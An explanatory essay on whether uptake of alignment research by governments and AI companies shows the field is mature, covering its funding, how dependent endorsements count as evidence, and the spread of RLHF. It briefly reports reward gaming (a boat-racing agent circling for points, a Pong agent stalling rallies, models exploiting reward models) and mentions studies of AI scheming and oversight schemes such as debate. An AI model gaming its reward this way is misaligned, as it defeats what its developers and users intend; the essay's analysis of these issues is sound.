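# Does adoption by governments and AI companies validate alignment research?

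## Alignment research, its patrons and its new adopters

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. A handful of philanthropic donors funded the field for most of its history. Since 2022, AI companies have built its methods into their products and release procedures, and several governments have set up institutes that employ its researchers and fund its projects. Some supporters take this adoption as a sign that the field has matured, meaning that its methods and results hold up when tested by people with no stake in them. Critics suspect that the same people and donors are now just working through companies and governments.

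### What alignment researchers work on

AI developers can rarely write down everything they want a system to do, so they pick something they can measure, such as a game score or a human judge's rating, and train the system to raise it. Sometimes the system does so in a way nobody had in mind. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of racing as expected, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

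Anyone watching that boat can see the problem, but *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains why researchers expect such problems to become harder to see. Language models are commonly trained using people's judgments of their answers, which works because judging a good answer is easier than writing one. That advantage disappears once a model knows more than its judges. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second system, often a copy of the first, attacks the first one's answer, and a person who could not have assessed the answer alone decides which system won. To test such schemes today, researchers choose a task where the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, let the supervisor use the scheme, and have the expert check the result. They hope that what works there will also work where no expert exists.

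Alignment is one part of AI safety, a looser term that also covers robustness to attack, tests for dangerous abilities and proposals for regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also include bias and privacy. Funders and those who compile funding data nearly always report figures for AI safety as a whole, so the sums below paid for much besides alignment research.

### The original patrons

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was by far the largest patron. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the foundation. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grant records, puts its AI safety giving at about $336 million out of $2.8 billion for all causes, including $46 million in 2023, when governments were already getting involved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder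 Jaan Tallinn, was second. It gave about $53 million to AI safety from 2019 onward, including about $30 million in 2023. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave between $20 million and $32 million in 2022, depending on the cutoff. FTX later went bankrupt, and recipients had to return many of the later grants.

Open Philanthropy, the main patron of alignment research, spent little on technical safety by the AI industry's standards, and the amounts were uneven. That spending rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding one of the field's future adopters five years before ChatGPT's release.

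Companies and universities also contributed in those years. The same funding survey estimates that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Conjecture cost about $32 million a year ($19 million to $54 million), and it cites a rough calculation that academic work on neighbouring topics was worth about as much to the field as the philanthropists' contribution. But the money earmarked for risks from advanced AI came from very few people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the foundation with "jumpstarting" the field from 2015, and on these numbers the claim is fair.

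### From ChatGPT to 2026

- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT. FTX collapses.
- **April 2023.** The British government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which becomes its safety institute.
- **October 2023.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announces a $10 million AI safety fund.
- **November 2023.** Governments hold the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announce safety institutes.
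- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. OpenAI disbands its Superalignment team, less than a year after announcing it.
- **January 2025.** President Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI.
- **February 2025.** Britain's institute becomes the AI Security Institute. In June the American one becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
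- **July 2025.** The British institute launches a research fund, the Alignment Project, initially worth £15 million according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.
- **September 2025.** California enacts SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models.
- **June 2026.** Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, starts a non-profit with members of its alignment team and researchers from the research group Timaeus, as the founders set out in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*.
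- **July 2026.** Resolution announces $160 million from Coefficient Giving, in the week of Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).
- **August 2026.** Coefficient Giving commits $352 million to AI safety in one month, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

### Did governments overtake the philanthropists?

One compiler tried to quantify the change in a dataset released in 2026. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, papers, grants and laws. The itemised grants total $764 million, almost all of it from 2014 onwards. Philanthropists supplied most of the $128 million recorded for 2014 to 2019. Recorded grants then came to about $59 million in 2020 and 2021, $242 million in 2022 and 2023, and $335 million in the following two and a half years, when governments were the largest source. The compiler concludes that governments overtook philanthropy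 around 2023.

The mix of actors behind the recorded events shifted in the same way. Researchers were responsible for five of the nine events up to 2013 (56%), and governments for none. From 2024 on, researchers were responsible for 29% of events, industry for 26% and governments for 24%.

The event shares deserve less weight. The compiler acknowledges using live sources to cover recent years in much finer detail than early ones. Summits and laws are also easy to find and date, while a university group that changes its research topic makes no announcement. Government's share of events surely rose, but the measured increase from zero to about a quarter depends partly on where one person looked.

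The headline claim about funding fails when checked. The dataset credits Open Philanthropy with $177 million in itemised grants over its whole history, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 alone and $351 million for 2025. The 2025 figure, from a single donor, is larger than the total the dataset records from all sources between January 2024 and June 2026. It also exceeds the dataset's government entries for all years, which total about $339 million.

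Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. Coefficient Giving's figures include security work and the training of new researchers; its technical safety grants were $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. But the dataset also counts the two kinds of funder differently. It records government programmes at their announced budgets, whether or not the money has been spent, while it records Open Philanthropy's grants individually and misses most of them. The largest government entry, $159 million for the British institute, matches the £100 million taskforce plus the full Alignment Project, which now stands at over £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million of that project's funding, so not all of it is government money. Likewise, the dataset lists $20 million from the US National Science Foundation, although Open Philanthropy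 supplied $5 million of that.

In the other direction, the British line seems to leave out most of the institute's running costs, about £50 million a year. Adding three years of those costs would lift the government total to a little over $500 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 and 2025 together and about half of what it expects to commit in 2026. Other private donors are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose numbers are often best guesses, lists the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy as rising from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, as rising from nothing to $250 million.

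Governments went from paying almost nothing for alignment research to paying hundreds of millions of dollars, but they did not replace the original patrons. The largest of those patrons is spending more than ever, and any claim that the field now relies on independent money must account for that spending.

### The argument from adoption

The UK AI Security Institute's page for the Alignment Project lists governments, AI companies and philanthropic funds as backers. The institute says their support reflects a "growing global consensus" that alignment is one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time.

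The argument that adoption validates alignment research is a serious one. Donors who already fear a danger will pay people to study it, so their money is weak evidence that the danger exists or that the research is any good. The new adopters had less reason to support the field. A company that delays a release or uses scarce computing power for safety tests gives its rivals an advantage, and it knows its own models better than any outside critic does. Ministries could spend their budgets on other things. Established scientists have reputations to lose, and the project's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, a Berkeley computer scientist known for her work in cryptography. If the field's central worry were peculiar to its first donors, people in these positions should have looked into it and moved on, but many stayed and some contributed money.

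How much this shows depends on what the backers agreed to. The consensus in the statement is about the urgency of a problem. According to the same page, current methods of training and control are probably insufficient for future systems, and a backer could agree with all of it while thinking the field's results so far are limited. Backers can also have other motives. In its launch announcement, the UK government argued that solving alignment would keep Britain competitive and remove a barrier to AI adoption, the lack of trust. It also invited further partners to join, and a fund looking for partners has good reason to describe the existing ones as a consensus.

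### Shared people and shared funders

Shazeda Ahmed, with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, gave a different account in the journal First Monday in 2024. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and trace how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and then notices that the community's ideas have reached companies, universities and governments. CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, writes in its summary of the work that the spread of members through industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into the debate. On this view, much of the field's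 apparent adoption by outsiders comes from its own members taking jobs in those organisations.

Coefficient Giving, the main patron, more or less confirms the mechanism and counts it as a success. In its letter, it describes making a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. According to the letter, over 80% of alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, and alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

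Ahmed and her colleagues do not show that the ideas are wrong, or that the people who hired these recruits failed to check them. Any young science has forums, summer schools and prizes, and its graduates spread sound ideas as well as unsound ones. The study also describes the community at the time of FTX's rise and fall, before the government institutes had much of a testing record.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* bears more directly on the quality of the work. It traces the ties around METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and began inside the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, went on to head safety at the American government's institute, and is married to someone who was then a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. The article's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith. Its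 larger complaint is that such a close circle gets too little outside criticism. Many researchers skip journals and conferences and publish on their own forums. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were busy. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. One group of academics compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour.

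Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that peer review takes about three months at even the fastest conferences, which is too long in a field where models change so quickly. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. These problems explain why people avoid the usual checks, but they don't provide a replacement, and adoption by a company is a doubtful one. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits was much lower than its bar for discussing AI's downsides.

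Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. That it pays for criticism of its own field suggests it doesn't shut out critics, but also shows how far its money reaches. If the network account is right, the number of adopters would have grown whether or not the research was sound, so a longer list of them is weak evidence that it is. Adoption is stronger evidence when the people who made the decision had examined the work and were free to reject it.

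## When adoption by others counts as evidence

Adopting alignment research can mean that a company hires an alignment researcher, a ministry funds a laboratory, or a developer trains its product with one of the field's techniques. The adopters agree to quite different things in each case, and how strongly their adoption counts as evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support.

### Three claims

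The *problem claim* is that advanced AI may behave in dangerous ways its makers did not intend. A *method claim* is that a particular technique does what it is meant to do on current systems. An example is the claim that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer) makes a model better at following instructions. The *sufficiency claim* is that the techniques will still work on systems more capable than people. An organization can accept some of these claims without accepting all of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, accepts the problem claim but doubts the sufficiency claim.

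Claims that a method works are the easiest to test through adoption. A developer that uses a technique in its product soon learns whether the product improved, and so do its customers. If the developer keeps paying for the technique when cheaper ones are available, the technique probably does something the developer wants, though that may not be what the researchers intended. A technique could make a chatbot more pleasant to use without reducing the dangers it was meant to address, and nobody could tell this from the sales figures.

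To test the problem claim, an adopter needs its own means of looking. A developer might search its unreleased models for signs of deception, or a government laboratory might run its own experiments, in both cases with a real chance of finding nothing. A minister who sets up an institute to find out whether there is a danger has only judged that the danger is worth checking. (That isn't nothing, but a 5% chance of disaster would justify the money.)

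Nobody can fully test the sufficiency claim yet. Partial tests are possible because AI systems already outdo people at some tasks, and experiments in which a weaker supervisor checks a stronger model are attempts at such a test. A developer could go further and take the serious risk of relying on a technique in work that no person can check. But as long as nothing visibly went wrong, outsiders could not tell a success from an unnoticed failure.

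Hiring alignment researchers does not directly test their claims. An employer who thinks the danger from AI is real and no method works has as much reason to hire them as one who thinks the methods work well, and perhaps more. Another employer might hire them to get good engineers or to reassure a regulator. If the new staff later run tests, the evidence comes from those tests rather than from the hiring.

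A field is mature if its results survive testing by people with no stake in the outcome, which is a separate claim from saying that its problem is real or that one of its techniques works. Earthquakes were just as deadly before anyone understood their causes, so a field can be right about its problem and still be immature. A mature field might also discover that its founders had exaggerated the problem. A working technique is a better sign of maturity, but engineers often find things that work without knowing why, and one success doesn't show that the rest of the literature is sound. Anyone who argues from adoption to maturity therefore has to show that the adopter's decision supports one of those two claims, and that the claim supports a conclusion about the state of the field.

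### How much one adopter is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 to 80%. For a single act of adoption, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of adoption if the field is mature ÷ probability of adoption if it is immature)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how many times more probable the adoption is if the field is mature than if it isn't.

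This example compares two adopters, using invented numbers. An eager adopter would adopt the research with probability 0.8 if the field were mature and 0.6 if it were immature. For a demanding adopter, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2. An observer starts at even odds that the field is mature.

| | Eager adopter | Demanding adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of adopting if the field is mature | 0.8 | 0.8 |
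| Probability of adopting if the field is immature | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood ratio of adoption | 1.33 | 4 |
| Observer's belief in maturity after adoption | 57% | 80% |
| Observer's belief in maturity after refusal | 33% | 20% |

Both adopters are equally likely to take up good research. They differ in how often they would take up bad research, which accounts for the whole gap between 57% and 80%. How often adopters would accept worthless work matters at least as much as how well qualified they are to recognise good work, which supporters of a field tend to stress.

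Two people can accept the same likelihood ratio and still disagree about the field if they start from different probabilities. A sceptic who starts at 10% would rise to about 13% after hearing of the eager adopter and to 31% after hearing of the demanding one.

In the bottom row of the table, an eager adopter's refusal lowers the observer's confidence by 17 points, while its acceptance raises it by only 7. A list of adopters leaves out everyone who looked at the research and declined, and when most candidates are eager, those refusals are more informative than the adoptions.

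Something similar happens when a source has an interest in the answer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a survey of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions. Of those with drug-company sponsors, only 5% did. A favourable study from a company thus tells the reader rather little, since nearly all of them are favourable, whereas an unfavourable one would be worth taking seriously. (Companies may have picked better drugs to sponsor, so the gap need not all be bias.)

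### Followers who add nothing

If five eager adopters decide independently, their likelihood ratios of 1.33 multiply to about 4.2, which raises an even prior to about 81%. Together they are slightly stronger evidence than one demanding adopter. But if four of the five copied the first, the observer's belief stays at 57%, however many copiers there are.

Goldman's paper, which is about how a layperson can choose between rival experts, explains why. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, so it is tempting to count each as another reliable witness. To see what a follower adds, Goldman splits the likelihood ratio for two believers into two factors. Applied to adopters, the split is:

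ratio for both = ratio for the first × (probability that the second follows if the field is mature ÷ probability that the second follows if it is immature)

A blind follower is certain to follow whether the research is good or bad, so the second factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. Goldman shows that the same can be true of a follower who isn't blind. Suppose the second adopter follows the first 40% of the time, whether the research is good or bad. The second factor is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Adoption by an agency that often declines to follow others therefore still adds no evidence if its choice of what to copy is unrelated to the quality of the research.

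A second adopter adds evidence when it is more likely to adopt good research than bad. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second adopter may reach its view separately, for example by running its own experiment. Or it may hear the first adopter's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and find that those objections fail. In either case, it might have caught a mistake. Even a modest difference helps a little. If the second adopter follows with probability 0.9 when the field is mature and 0.8 when it isn't (invented numbers again), belief that the field is mature rises from 57% to 60%.

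Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that without contrary evidence, we may treat experts' opinions as independent and simply count them. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. That worry applies directly to alignment research, given its shared donors and training programmes. Two companies or institutes might never have discussed the subject with each other and still rely on the judgment of the same few people.

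### Followers who add something

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many people hold a view is often a bad way to judge it, but denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless as evidence. Goldman stipulates that the followers in his argument are undiscerning, whereas real followers usually chose whom to follow. If they are good at telling experts from frauds, their choice is informative even when they never check any of the expert's claims.

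The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that an opinion often adds support even when it depends on someone else's. Barnett explains her argument in *Belief Dependence* with an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. His agreement with her seems to count for something if he double-checks the answer first, or if he doesn't check it but has satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic.

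Barnett replies by asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. If Chad always double-checks the answers he steals from Beth but never changes them, the observer knows beforehand that he will agree with her, so his agreement adds nothing. If he would catch half of her mistakes and never spoil a correct answer, his agreement is evidence that the answer is right. For example, if Beth gets five answers in six right, his agreement raises the chance that her answer is right from 83% to 91%.

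If Chad vets Beth before copying her exam answers, his judgment that she is reliable is evidence. Once an observer knows of that judgment, the copying adds nothing, since Chad's good opinion of Beth would count just as much if he had missed the exam. Likewise, when an institution investigates a research group and then funds it, the investigation is evidence, and the grant announcement adds nothing to it. It also helps to know whether the institution ever turns anyone down. If no applicant has ever failed its due diligence, passing is weak evidence, as is Chad's double-checking if he never changes an answer.

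In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If they all say that a certain chicken is male, an observer should be 90% confident, the same as if one person had said so, because they would all make the same mistakes. This is true even if they have never met. Similarly, if five safety institutes ran the same test on the same model and got the same result, they would have ruled out mistakes in running it, but a flaw in the test's design would mislead all five.

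The variety of checkers therefore matters as well as their number. *The value of independence between experts*, a 2024 paper, argues that groups that examine a hypothesis from a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept it in error. A cryptographer or statistician would probably look for different faults in alignment research than someone trained in the field's own programmes.

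Copying among adopters weakens the evidence for the research but is not evidence against it. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that the field is mature and rises to 81% after hearing of five apparently independent adopters. If they then learn that four of the five were copying, they should drop to 57%. To fall below 50%, they would need evidence that is more likely if the field is immature than if it is mature, such as results that outsiders fail to replicate.

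### Why organisations come to do the same things

Social scientists have several accounts of how organisations converge on a practice whether or not it works. If one of them applies to alignment research, adoption is likely even when the field is immature, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and adoption is weak evidence that the field is mature.

In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in an established field grow more alike even as they try to change. They called this process *isomorphism* and distinguished three forms. Under coercive isomorphism, an organisation conforms to what a government, a funder or another powerful body expects of it. Under mimetic isomorphism, an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that looks successful. Normative isomorphism works through the professions, whose members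 carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next. They expected the concentration of resources, the ambiguity of goals and the uncertainty of technology to affect isomorphism.

Alignment research scores high on all of those. It has had few donors, its goals are hard to measure, and nobody is sure which techniques work. The theory would therefore predict considerable convergence among AI companies and safety institutes even if the research were poor. The theory has limits, however. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed convergence was more important than divergence, although their influence has left a one-sided picture. Companies that faced the same pressures but acted differently also count as evidence.

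People can also converge on the same choice when each of them reasons sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something that has an even chance of being worthwhile. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people chose but not their hints.

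The later survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the model with three people. Ann has nobody to observe, so she follows her hint. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol infers that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh an unfavourable hint of her own, so she adopts whatever her hint. Later arrivals learn nothing from Carol's choice, so they are in the same position she was and adopt too. In such an *informational cascade*, a thousand adoptions may rest on the private information of two people, one of whom may have decided by tossing a coin.

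Cascades often go wrong. In the 1992 model, if each hint is right 75% of the time, a long line of people settles on the correct choice about 81% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the line gets it right about 63% of the time, hardly better than asking one person. If everyone could see the hints as well as the choices, a long enough line would almost certainly find the right answer.

Publishing evidence therefore helps a great deal. If private hints are right 75% of the time, an average of ten public pieces of evidence per thousand people raises the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81% to 98%, even though each piece is no better than a single private hint. When a safety institute publishes what it found, later adopters can reason from that evidence instead of knowing only that the institute supports the research.

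Bikhchandani and colleagues give a real example from medicine. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate of tonsillectomy and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was variation in medical opinion. One would expect this variation if doctors were following their neighbours, though it doesn't prove that they were. Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest that scientific theories can spread through cascades, with their success depending partly on the reputation of early supporters. One of their examples is the correct belief that the earth is round, which very few people have checked for themselves.

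*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) also considers the people and institutions that promote techniques. It defines a management fashion as a relatively short-lived collective belief, spread by consultants, gurus, business schools and the business press, that a technique is at the forefront of progress. Managers often can't tell which technique is best, but their shareholders and staff expect them to use rational methods, so they adopt what looks rational. DiMaggio and Powell make a similar argument. The management scholar Aksom, comparing the two approaches, explains that fashion adds a demand for constant improvement. Once everyone uses a technique, it no longer looks like progress, so managers need a new one.

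Abrahamson's example is the quality circle, a regular meeting at which workers discuss how to improve the product. One estimate put adoption in the early 1980s at 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted quality circles had dropped them by 1987. Anyone who had judged the technique by its wide adoption would soon have had reason to doubt that judgment.

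Abrahamson thinks managers adopt fashionable techniques partly because they have real technical and economic problems and hope to learn something. A fashion can start from a real need, and some of what it leaves behind may be useful. The 2021 survey of cascades notes that most real cases mix learning from others with rewards, punishments and other influences. A government's decision to set up a safety institute probably has more than one cause too.

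Later adopters in a cascade copy the first few and add no information, so modest contrary evidence can end the cascade. A fashion fades as its novelty wears off. Isomorphism can last much longer because laws, funders and professional standards keep up the pressure to conform. An adoption that survives contrary evidence and changes of taste is therefore unlikely to be only a cascade or a fashion, although a legal requirement or an entrenched profession could still be sustaining it.

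### Five questions to ask of an adopter

1. **Which claim did the adopter rely on?** A developer that uses a technique relies on a method claim, and possibly only on the claim that customers like the result. A government that funds research into an unsolved problem relies on the problem claim. Neither has endorsed the sufficiency claim, unless it acted in a way that would make sense only if the techniques will go on working.

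2. **Who decided, and with what ties to the field?** A decision by people who came from the same donors and training programmes mostly repeats a judgment that is already on the record. Ties don't make the decision wrong, and people inside a field often know its weaknesses best. The deciding officials may also have had colleagues without such ties who could have blocked the decision, in which case it counts for more.

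3. **What would the adopter have gained anyway?** A company may get a better product, a better reputation or an easier time with regulators, and a government may get a summit or a place among its allies. The larger these gains, the more probable the adoption was even if the research was poor. It is worth asking what the same company did with safety measures that brought it no such benefit.

4. **What did it check or pay?** These are different kinds of evidence. Payment shows that the adopter was serious, but so were the original patrons. Checking counts for more, provided that the check could have failed and the adopter would have acted on a failure. Published results are better still, because other people can find the mistakes.

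5. **Did adoption survive when its sponsors lost favour?** When the people who championed a programme leave, their networks and enthusiasm can no longer explain why it continues. The change of American administration in January 2025 provides a test of this kind. Neither outcome settles the matter. Contracts, statutes and habit can keep a useless programme going. Abrahamson, for his part, notes that a technique may lose popularity simply because the problem it addressed has gone away, and a new government may drop a sound programme because its predecessor started it.

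## Training on human preferences: from safety research to standard product

RLHF has spread further beyond its original backers than anything else alignment researchers have worked on. Almost every company that sells a chatbot, including those whose leaders think the field's worries are silly, now trains it on people's preferences between answers. If widespread adoption can show that a field is mature, RLHF should be the easiest example to show it with.

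### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further writing exercises. The example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 retrained in three steps.

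First, people write good answers to a sample of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. The resulting model is the starting point for the later steps.

Second, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a separate network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, r. The scores have to predict people's choices according to this formula:

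probability that a person prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. It gives 50% if the scores are equal, 73% for a lead of one point, and 88% for a lead of two. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Ranking is an efficient way to collect these choices, since someone who ranks nine answers has compared 36 pairs.

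Third, the language model practises. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model has seen only a limited sample of human judgments, and a language model that chases its scores too hard will find answers it overrates. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training score = r(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability under the starting model)

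The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 (an invented value) and training has made an answer ten times more likely. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty is about 1.15 points. Training will favour the answer only if its score from the reward model is high enough to make up for that.

Like the points in the boat-racing game, the reward model is a measurable substitute for what people want. The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit differences between the substitute and what people want, but it doesn't remove those differences.

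### From backflips to chatbots

Computer scientists had been training agents on human ratings and comparisons for years, mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the approach up to modern neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip that looked closer to the goal. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips, a behaviour nobody knew how to write a scoring rule for.

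The researchers also found an early example of the method failing. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, and an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gave safety as one motive for the method. It cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and argued that communicating people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing worries about misalignment. It also gave a practical motive, that reinforcement learning could do far more if it no longer needed a precisely written goal. Open Philanthropy had made its $30 million grant to OpenAI three months before the paper appeared. The method therefore came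 from within the network of alignment research's funders, but it appealed to people outside that network from the start.

Over the next few years, OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models, first to continue text in a given style and then to summarise. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, later became chief scientist of the British safety institute. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 and the 2022 papers.

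About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings used to train InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT's answers included invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the first group's tastes.

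The gains in safety were more modest. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but about as many without that instruction and considerably more when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues considered its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. A month later, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a variant that uses a model for much of the judging. The developer writes a short list of principles. The model drafts answers to harmful requests, criticises the drafts against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewrites. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices replace human comparisons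 about harm, but people still judge helpfulness. The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF. Anthropic needed fewer people to read unpleasant text, and outsiders could read the principles, but the training now depended on how well a model interpreted them.

Research on RLHF grew with the products. The 2026 dataset on the field's history records 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021, 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. That is a 71-fold increase in four years, while AI safety papers as a whole increased 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. Part of the increase comes from new vocabulary, since one of the search terms, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023. Still, the dataset's explanation is persuasive: RLHF stopped being a safety topic and became a standard part of machine learning.

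### Why rivals adopted it

OpenAI would have had a financial reason to use RLHF even if nobody there had worried about advanced AI. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and even the smallest one had beaten GPT-3 in the contractors' ratings. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than building bigger models, at least for the tasks their customers had. They also warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", their term for performance lost elsewhere because of the training. They reduced this loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the final training step.

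Companies with little sympathy for alignment research also found it worthwhile to train on human preferences. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, but in 2023 Meta used more than a million human comparisons to train its Llama 2 models. (Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Meta but left in 2008.) DeepSeek, a Chinese developer financed by a hedge fund, trained its R1 reasoning model mostly with automatic checks of answers, then added reward models of human preference for general questions.

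These companies learned of the technique from OpenAI, but they could judge it for themselves by training a model with and without it and comparing the results. For Llama 3, Meta tried the usual reinforcement learning step but chose DPO instead because it needed less computing power and performed better. DPO learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. A company that replaces part of a method after testing it has clearly examined whether the method works.

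The adoption of preference training is therefore strong evidence that it makes language models more useful to the people who use them, but much weaker evidence that alignment research is mature. Still, a field with no technical substance probably wouldn't have produced such a technique. Some of the credit belongs to earlier work on learning from preferences, and the formula that connects scores to choices dates from 1952.

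If commercial convenience drives adoption, the field's ideas that are less useful in products should also spread less, and this appears to be true. *Scalable oversight*, the work on debate and other ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, is closer to the field's central worry than RLHF is, but does less for a present-day product. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safetywashing* that it had gained traction among Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers with links to effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the field's early funding, but that the wider research community had shown limited interest.

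### What alignment benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* mainly examines whether companies can pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues worked mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy has funded, so this criticism came from inside the network.

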